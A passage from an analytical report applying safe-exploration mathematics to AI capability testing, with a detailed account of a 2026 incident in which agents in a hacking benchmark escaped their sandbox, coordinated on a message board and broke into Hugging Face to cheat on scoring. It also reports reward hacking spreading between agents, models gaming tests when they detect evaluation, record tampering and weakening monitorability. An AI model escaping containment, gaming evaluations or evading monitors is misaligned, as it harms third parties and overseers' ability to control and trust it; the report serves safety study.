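ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come with no rules or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own models. The standard run already used maximum reasoning effort, so higher effort cannot explain the difference. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it scored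 100% with an adapter.

Moving from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added 7.6 points on the standard harness, while changing the harness added 30 to 37. An evaluator who assumed that a new model was a bigger change than a new harness would have been wrong, at least on this test. Puzzles are harmless, but hacking scores have jumped in the same way, as GPT-4 Turbo's did when researchers gave it better tools.

A little extra training can also change a model's tendencies. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, which had nothing to do with ethics or politics. On a chosen set of ordinary questions, the original model never gave misaligned answers, but the retrained model did about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The two models are almost the same query if distance is measured by the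 amount of training. Evaluators often retrain a model to elicit its abilities, and this may also change the chance that it tries something harmful.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by trying every harness and tool they have under the strictest isolation, where any jump in ability can do the least harm, and only then relaxing the isolation a little at a time. But they may not have found the best harness, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to know when they have brought out everything a model can do. If somebody finds a better harness after the isolation has been relaxed, every certificate from the earlier tests would apply to a weaker system than the one now running.

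### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers argued about a version of premise 3 in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

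Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. An arithmetic test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer hides progress on individual digits. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

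Both sides could be right about the same model when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

However gradually the left-hand column rises, the right-hand column stays near zero for most of the range and then rises sharply. When success at each step goes from 90% to 99%, success at the whole task goes from about 0.5% to about 60%.

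The right-hand column does satisfy a Lipschitz condition. If p is the chance of success at each step, the chance of completing the 50-step task is p⁵⁰, whose slope is 50p⁴⁹ and never exceeds 50. For a task with k steps the limit is k, so longer tasks need a larger L. But an evaluator who estimated the slope from safe models, with p between 80% and 90%, would see regular data and get about 0.05, which is a thousand times too low.

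The same arithmetic explains some of the jumps between harnesses. Suppose a new harness lets the model notice a failed step and retry it once. A step that succeeded 90% of the time now succeeds 99% of the time, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60% with the model unchanged.

The results of Schaeffer and colleagues give evaluators a reason to track the success rate on each step of a task. If that rate changes smoothly, it gives early warning that the score for the whole task does not. To turn it into a probability of harm, the evaluator also needs to know how many steps the attack has, whether failures are independent and whether the model can find a shorter route.

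Later work partly supports each side. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from the results of weaker models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Smooth scoring therefore removes many of the jumps, but probably not all.

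Even a smooth curve is useful only to someone who knows where it turns upwards. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People could extrapolate the loss curve to 0.76, but they could not tell from it that the mathematical results would appear there.

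### How a steady gain can bring a sudden harm

Harm might jump suddenly even if every capability score rose gradually. The four-barrier example assumes that each doubling of run length breaks at most one barrier. Suppose all four barriers accept the same administrator's password. The evaluators count four intact barriers after runs of one, eight and 32 hours. In the 64-hour run the agent finds the password and the count drops to zero, though the agent's skill at searching for passwords may have grown smoothly with time.

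Self-copying has a threshold of a different kind. Suppose each copy of an escaped agent makes R further copies, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, the expected total number of copies is 1/(1 − R):

- with R = 0.5, the total is 2
- with R = 0.9, it is 10
- with R = 0.99, it is 100
- with R above 1, the expected total has no limit until the agent runs out of machines.

If R rose from 0.99 to 1.01, a test that measured it would show only a small change, but the harm would go from an expensive clean-up to an outbreak that may never end. Adding agents can also add abilities that no single agent has, as in the July 2026 incident.

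Evaluators can sometimes impose a limit instead of assuming one. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and a device on the only cable out of the building lets through at most 1 megabyte per second. In an eight-hour run, no more than 28.8 gigabytes can leave, which is under 3% of the weights, however capable the model is. This limit is as reliable as the heater's limit on the water tank because it depends on the equipment, not on a theory of how AI abilities grow. Using separate passwords for the four barriers would similarly remove one cause that could make them all fail together.

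Such limits reduce only the dangers that depend on the quantity they control. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights, but a program that attacks a hospital might fit into a few kilobytes. Evaluators need a different limit for that danger, and it is hard to think of a physical one that still allows the agent to use the internet.

### Mapping abilities with a Gaussian process

Some researchers already use regularity to save on testing. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, apply a Gaussian process to language-model abilities with a method called ACE. It works as follows:

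1. A language model divides a subject into areas and then into narrower capabilities, and writes test questions for each. For mathematics, it produced 78 capabilities in ten areas, with 8,529 questions.
2. Another program turns the written description of each capability into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. The researchers then compress these lists into positions on a two-dimensional map.
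3. They test the model on two randomly chosen capabilities, and a Gaussian process predicts its scores on the rest.
4. The algorithm chooses the next capability to test, updates the predictions and repeats.

For step 4, the researchers compared two rules. One picks the capability with the most uncertain score, and the other picks the test that should most reduce uncertainty over the whole map. They used half of the 78 capabilities for learning and the other half to check the predictions for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

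ACE assumes that the score is a smooth function of position on the map. This is plausible for mathematics, where a model that can solve linear equations can usually factor expressions. The experiment provides some evidence for the assumption, but it measured average error, and safe exploration depends on the worst error. A map that is accurate for 38 capabilities and badly wrong for one would have a low average error and could still lead to a violation.

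The distance between two descriptions may also be a poor guide to how much they differ in danger. "Explain how engineers fixed this flaw" and "explain how to exploit this flaw" differ by a few words, and a text encoder may well place them close together. Neither of ACE's rules for choosing tests includes a safety constraint, which algebra tests don't need. If applied to dangerous abilities, a rule that seeks out the most uncertain capability would choose tests without regard to danger, as the algorithm that mapped the lake did.

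In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model invent open-ended tasks for another. The method found thousands of abilities, along with surprising successes and failures. A failure is surprising when successes on similar tasks suggested a different result. Such a search could help evaluators find where small changes to a test produce large changes in the result, provided that the tasks it invents are harmless.

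### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A different kind of regularity concerns the number of queries. A behaviour that never appears in a thousand test prompts may appear many times among a billion real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviours from a small test.

They work with the probability that a given prompt leads to the unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful text, testers can calculate this probability from the model's word-by-word predictions, without waiting for the model to produce the text. Most prompts have a tiny probability, so they focus on the highest one in the sample and how it grows as the sample gets larger. They found that, after a suitable transformation, the highest values lie close to a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of prompts.

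Suppose, hypothetically, that the highest probability of the behaviour is 1 in 10⁸ among 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. If the exponent, which has halved from 8 to 4, halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about 1 in 100 among 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 10 among 100,000. A tester who had only watched for the behaviour in the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen it.

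Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions. The forecasts held up over as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. This evidence is attractive for safe exploration because the measurements come from the safe side and still give information about events that have not happened yet.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. The first assumption fails if an attacker searches for the worst prompt or if users change what they ask. A new model or harness also changes the probabilities, so the tester needs a fresh sample. The forecast covers only more queries of the same kind, so it doesn't predict what happens when an evaluator gives an agent a new tool or a longer run.

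## Whether violations can be seen, and whether the tested system stays the same

Even a correct limit on how fast danger grows helps only if the readings are accurate and still describe the system under test. Premise 4 says that evaluators see violations and shrinking margins in time to act. Premise 5 says that the system does not change during the search or react to it. SafeOpt's mathematics puts both into one line. After query number t, the experimenter receives

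y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t

Here f never changes, and the noise ε_t averages zero and has a known limit on its size. The experimenter gets each reading before choosing the next query, and the reading must measure safety itself. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) treats reward and safety as separate functions, and the learner receives a noisy value of the safety function in every round.

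### Why bias is worse than noise

Many later algorithms, including the StageOpt method of Sui and colleagues, allow large errors if they are rare enough. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) writes the condition as

E[ exp(λε_t), given everything before the reading ] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every number λ

where R sets the scale of the noise. This condition rules out a constant error. If a gauge always reads b too high and has no other fault, the left side is exp(λb), so the condition requires b ≤ λR²/2 for every positive λ. A small enough λ breaks it, however large R is.

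A simple example shows the effect of a biased gauge. The threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is correctly set to 2, and the true value at the tested point is 0.2. Beyond this point the function falls as steeply as the constant allows, so only the next 0.1 is safe. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the experimenter sets the lower bound two standard errors below the average reading. The table gives typical results for a gauge with only this random error and for one that also reads 0.3 too high.

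| Readings | Lower bound, sound gauge | Extra distance certified | Lower bound, biased gauge | Extra distance certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.60 | none | −0.30 | none |
| 16 | 0.00 | none | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1,600 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

More readings with the sound gauge bring the experimenter closer to the true limit of 0.1 without passing it, but more readings with the biased gauge make things worse. At a distance of 0.15 the true value is −0.1, but the biased gauge will typically read about 0.2, so the experimenter records another safe query and continues. A constant upward bias b has the same effect as lowering the threshold from h to h − b. In this example, expansion would stop only near a true value of −0.3, after a series of violations that all looked safe.

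A bias does less damage when its maximum size is known. LoSBO, the algorithm that relies only on a slope and an error limit E, does not assume that errors average zero. An experimenter who knows the bias cannot exceed 0.3 can add 0.3 to E and accept smaller steps. AI evaluators would therefore need to know how large the errors in their readings can be, including any error that every reading shares.

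### When a violation comes to light

Evaluators may see a violation at once, months later, only with the help of outsiders, or never.

AISI detected one violation immediately. It had misconfigured a hacking evaluation, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert, but did no damage and leaked no information. A safe explorer can handle a violation that is seen this quickly, because the bad reading arrives before the next query and the evaluators can stop.

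Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much slower discovery. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July 2026. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

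Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but seven months had passed since the January incident. A team running one test a week would have made about 30 more queries in that time, relying on a record that was missing a violation.

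Delay alone would not break SafeOpt's guarantee, because a query that produces no reading leaves the safe set unchanged. The guarantee breaks when evaluators treat the absence of an alarm as a safe reading. They could instead wait until a run has been reviewed before using it to expand the safe set, which would slow testing but preserve the guarantee.

Outsiders may notice what a developer has not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a threshold for the models' abilities and not a harmful test run. METR also had extensive non-public data, which most outsiders never see. (The next section traces how the July 2026 break-in came to light.)

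Evaluators can estimate how many violations they miss. AISI checked an automatic monitor for cheating against cases that people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If such a monitor caught 80% of those cases and flagged 40 runs, the evaluators would estimate 50 cases in total. But the cases people identified would not include cheating too subtle for them to notice, so the true total could be higher.

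Anthropic relies partly on repetition to close this gap. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the company's argument, which covers reversible harms from its internal use of its models. A model that meant to do harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors operate, and Anthropic would probably catch at least one and prevent the rest. Repetition helps if the monitor's misses are independent, because they average out like noise, but it doesn't correct a shared blind spot, which works like the biased gauge. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. If all ten fall in a set of transcripts that no scan covers, as the January incident did, the chance is zero.

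### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model, mentioned earlier, is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the suspicion appeared to affect a real choice. cheema gives corresponding figures of 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

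Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its Risk Report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. But an evaluator would need to know the direction and size of the effect on behaviour to correct a biased measurement, and Anthropic has barely estimated them.

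*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of both questions for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released alongside Mythos 5.2. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

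If the result holds up, and the safety function is the share of honest runs, an evaluator whose test is obvious to the model will measure 0.93 where a less obvious test would give 0.66. Running the obvious test a thousand times would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 0.93. The full bias may be larger than this gap of 0.27, because the runs without the extra line were also tests, and the model may have recognized some of them.

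Evaluators also cannot just subtract 0.27, because a model does not always behave better when it believes it is being tested. In AISI's hacking challenge, Mythos 5 often reasoned, wrongly, that the real people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Plausibly, the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is about. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks its conduct is being tested, but if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise with imaginary targets, attacking them may seem harmless.

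Evaluation awareness also affects the tests' safety and usefulness differently. If a model recognized every test and behaved well in each, the tests would do no harm but would reveal little about real use. The tests become dangerous if the model recognizes them less often as the evaluators expand the safe set. Short, artificial runs would give high readings, and the evaluators would use these to certify a longer, more realistic run that the model did not take for a test. In peralice's experiment, one line of text was enough to change the result, even though the two queries were otherwise nearly identical.

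It would help to compare runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it does not, but runs without suspicion are becoming rare. At AISI's 96% rate of suspicion, a thousand runs would include only 40 without it. If none of those 40 contained a violation, the true violation rate in such runs could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). The 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways.

For this reason, even good results can be hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Either cause would produce the same test results. A model may also underperform on purpose. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting this.

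METR addressed the wider question of whether a developer's methods would reveal a problem if there were one. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of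 the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

This is a serious doubt, because a method that would report low risk whether the risk is low or high provides very little evidence. Suppose a company's methods report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk should then raise someone's confidence that the risk is low from 50% to only 54%.

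### A function that drifts

SafeOpt also assumes that an old reading remains true. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, relax this assumption. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, lets the safety function change with time, provided that the experimenter knows a limit L(t) on how far its value at any point can move between time t and the next:

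|f(x, t+1) − f(x, t)| ≤ L(t)

With a threshold of 0, a point x certifies x′ if

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0

This is SafeOpt's rule with an extra deduction for drift. The algorithm also widens each old interval by the drift limit at every time step before combining it with new data, so a certificate weakens with age. Suppose a point has a lower bound of 1.0, L is 2 and the drift limit is 0.1 per step. If new data do not tighten the interval, this happens:

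| Steps since the last useful reading | Lower bound | Distance certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | The point can no longer certify even itself |

TVSafeOpt's safe set can shrink, unlike SafeOpt's, which can only grow. If the set becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point in the safe set is safe at every time step. They guarantee a nearly optimal answer only if the function eventually stops changing. In tests on artificial functions, TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt and found better points. It also kept gas compressors within their limits in a realistic simulation.

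The guarantee holds only if L(t) is correct. If the function in the table fell by 0.2 per step, its value after nine steps could be −0.8 at a point the algorithm still certified. An engineer may know how quickly a compressor wears out, but it is unclear what could provide a similar estimate of how quickly an AI model changes.

Evaluators can remove much of the drift in a single model by freezing its weights, wiping its memory and starting each run from a fresh copy. When a model keeps learning between tests, frequent testing helps only if evaluators know how much the model can change from one test to the next, and that limit is harder to find. The amount of training is a poor guide to it, as the GPT-4o experiment with insecure code showed, and the bound in Constrained Policy Optimization can be too loose to help.

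### Cheating that spreads between agents

Freezing the weights is also not enough to keep the tested system the same if agents can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

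When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Each network experiment had 256 agents, and every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours.

| Comparison | Cheated after exposure | Cheated otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accepted cheat in the team's file, or only honest work | 94% | 4% |
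| A new problem with an empty file, after seeing an accepted cheat or an empty file on the first problem | 70% | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in the network, or none | 44% | 2% |

Cheats spread even when they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Three rounds after the first measurement, 30% of agents in the networks were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

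The weights were fixed throughout, so the change came from what the agents read. For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. If the safety function is the share of agents that follow the rule, it fell by 0.77 in one step. A drift limit large enough to allow that fall would leave almost nothing to certify, because the function only ranges from 0 to 1.

The spread also means that agents in a team are not independent queries. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, n agents give an evaluator as much information about the average rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With 256 agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. An evaluator who treated all 256 as independent would calculate an interval about five times too narrow.

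Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so other kinds of misbehaviour may spread less easily. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect also faded when agents started afresh. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

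Evaluators can therefore treat a whole team as one query, wipe every shared file between runs, and include the number of agents as a test condition. This would restore much of the independence that SafeOpt needs, as long as the agents have no other way to pass information from one run to the next. The drawback is that a run with 256 agents then yields one reading instead of 256. But as Vaid points out, testing agents only in isolation would miss the problem.

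### Readings that need no cooperation from the model

A defender of safe exploration can answer much of this by pointing to readings that don't depend on how the model behaves. Equipment outside the sandbox can record every connection that leaves it, and the record is the same whether or not the model detects a test. For a constraint such as "no contact with outside systems", this measures the safety function almost directly. AISI's security alert was a reading of this kind. Errors in such readings are mostly engineering faults, such as an unmonitored exit, which evaluators can look for before the test.

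Outside records are less useful for judging intentions or noticing a plan before the agent carries it out, so developers commonly have a second model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible in AISI's pre-release tests. They found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the invalid justifications in Mythos 5's reasoning could make monitoring harder. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

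Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the trend partly to models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers can instead read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works. Vaid did this with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a detector trained to recognize when the model had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent with explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The difference is consistent with agents treating acceptance as permission, but the uncertainty ranges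 overlap considerably.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has made progress on tools that translate its models' internal activity into text, and these are becoming the basis of monitors that the company already runs in production. But the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

SafeOpt would also need an upper bound on the errors in these readings. Evaluators can measure the errors on runs where they know what the model was doing, such as runs with behaviour they planted themselves. They would then have to assume that the tool is as accurate on dangerous behaviour that arose by itself, and on the next model. Until someone can support that assumption, evaluators could use a worrying reading to halt an expansion, but not a reassuring one to certify a new test as safe.

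## The July 2026 evaluation that broke into another company

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best-documented case of a capability test causing harm outside the test, and it is relevant to all six premises. It was not a failure of safe exploration as such, because OpenAI was not expanding a safe set step by step.

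### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking. It also let some agents reason for far longer than any customer's agent can.

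Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release.

OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It could install software only through an internal package service, which fetched it from the internet. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

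The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | In training runs, agents begin leaving each other notes on the package service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using these notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are exchanging messages. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
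| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the package service. Staff discover that someone has gained administrator control of it, fix the known flaws and rebuild it, which also deletes the messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
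| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to begin stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents made contact through the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI to analyse them. They expect that some of the AI's errors remain.

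The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the ExploitGym benchmark was scored, so that they could cheat on it. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data and source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

### The six premises in practice

**A safe start.** OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure, but the package service had flaws nobody knew about, and the agents got out through it. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend than the original mistake, because agents had already reached the internet in May and taken control of the package service in June. The repaired service made the sandbox a new environment with no safety record, so the first run in it was a new query. A cautious tester would have begun with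 a short run by one agent. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with outside systems. That constraint is clear enough, but ExploitGym's score did not measure whether the agents kept to it. An agent that failed its task would have scored zero whether it stayed inside its sandbox or attacked another company.

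The score was also an unreliable measure of hacking skill. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. The benchmark's published description had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained each one, so they did not simply submit the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that all this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

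**Regularity.** Many agents together did things that a single agent probably could not have done. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on a task because the results would help the others. An evaluator could not have predicted this by carefully measuring what one agent would do to raise its own score.

Adding agents also makes it much more likely that at least one will take a rare first step. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a trial with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 has an 86% chance. Once a board exists, other agents can find it and join. More than 50 were posting on the main board within a few hours of its first message. A smaller trial in which no agent started a board would therefore be weak evidence about the larger run.

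Agents were also more likely to use the message board if they reasoned for longer or had very hard tasks. The 198 tasks (22% of the 898) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally given many persistent agents tasks they could finish only by cheating.

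OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but did not take them as evidence that the safety margin was shrinking. By the end of June, OpenAI's agents had got past the separation between agents, the block on internet access and the access controls on a shared service. A count like the one in the four-barrier example would have fallen each time. OpenAI treated the July outage as a security fault, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing at full scale. The leaders who handled that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent use it in May.

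The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the violation before OpenAI, the tester, had traced it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI's alert two days later concerned attacks on its own systems, and some ExploitGym runs were still going. OpenAI learned of the violation nine days after it began.

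Safe Bayesian optimization assumes that the system being tested stays the same, but these runs influenced one another throughout. Agents passed on tools, findings and unfinished work, and one agent gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. Cheating also spread in Vaid's experiments between agents that could see each other's work.

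Deleting the messages on 6 July did not restore the original conditions. OpenAI had trained the research model during the months when agents were leaving notes for each other, and later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common over one of the training runs involved. The rebuilt service was empty, but the model had probably already learned to look for a place to leave messages. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, which makes those records less reliable as evidence.

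Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials afterwards. A developer that accepts a small chance of escape is partly accepting it on behalf of other people. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, and the harm was modest largely because they used that access to look for clues about a scoring program.

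### The case that this was poor practice

OpenAI's findings support the more hopeful view that the company had suitable safeguards but failed to apply them to its tests. In its technical report, OpenAI says the system it offers customers for reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. Using OpenAI's production instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

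McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, similarly argued that the incident was more about containment than about attackers, and that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Sophos sells security products, but the timeline gives his argument a good deal of support. People at OpenAI had a chance to stop a run on 27 June and another to restart more cautiously on 7 July, and neither step required a new scientific idea.

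The technical claims deserve more caution. OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, including at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so they may do less well on other kinds. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring in a very large test. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. They could do much less than 700, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

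Some production safeguards would also defeat the purpose of the test. A filter that blocks hacking would block ExploitGym itself, and instructions to stay within bounds could hide what a model can do. Monitoring avoids this problem because it can let the agent work freely until the agent does something dangerous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, rejects the hopeful reading. He writes that OpenAI wrongly considers the problem mostly prosaic. He has some support from the finding by Wijk and colleagues that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Better isolation would have contained those agents without changing their willingness to attack. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned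 models*, the company explains that it first understood the case mainly as a security issue and later traced it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

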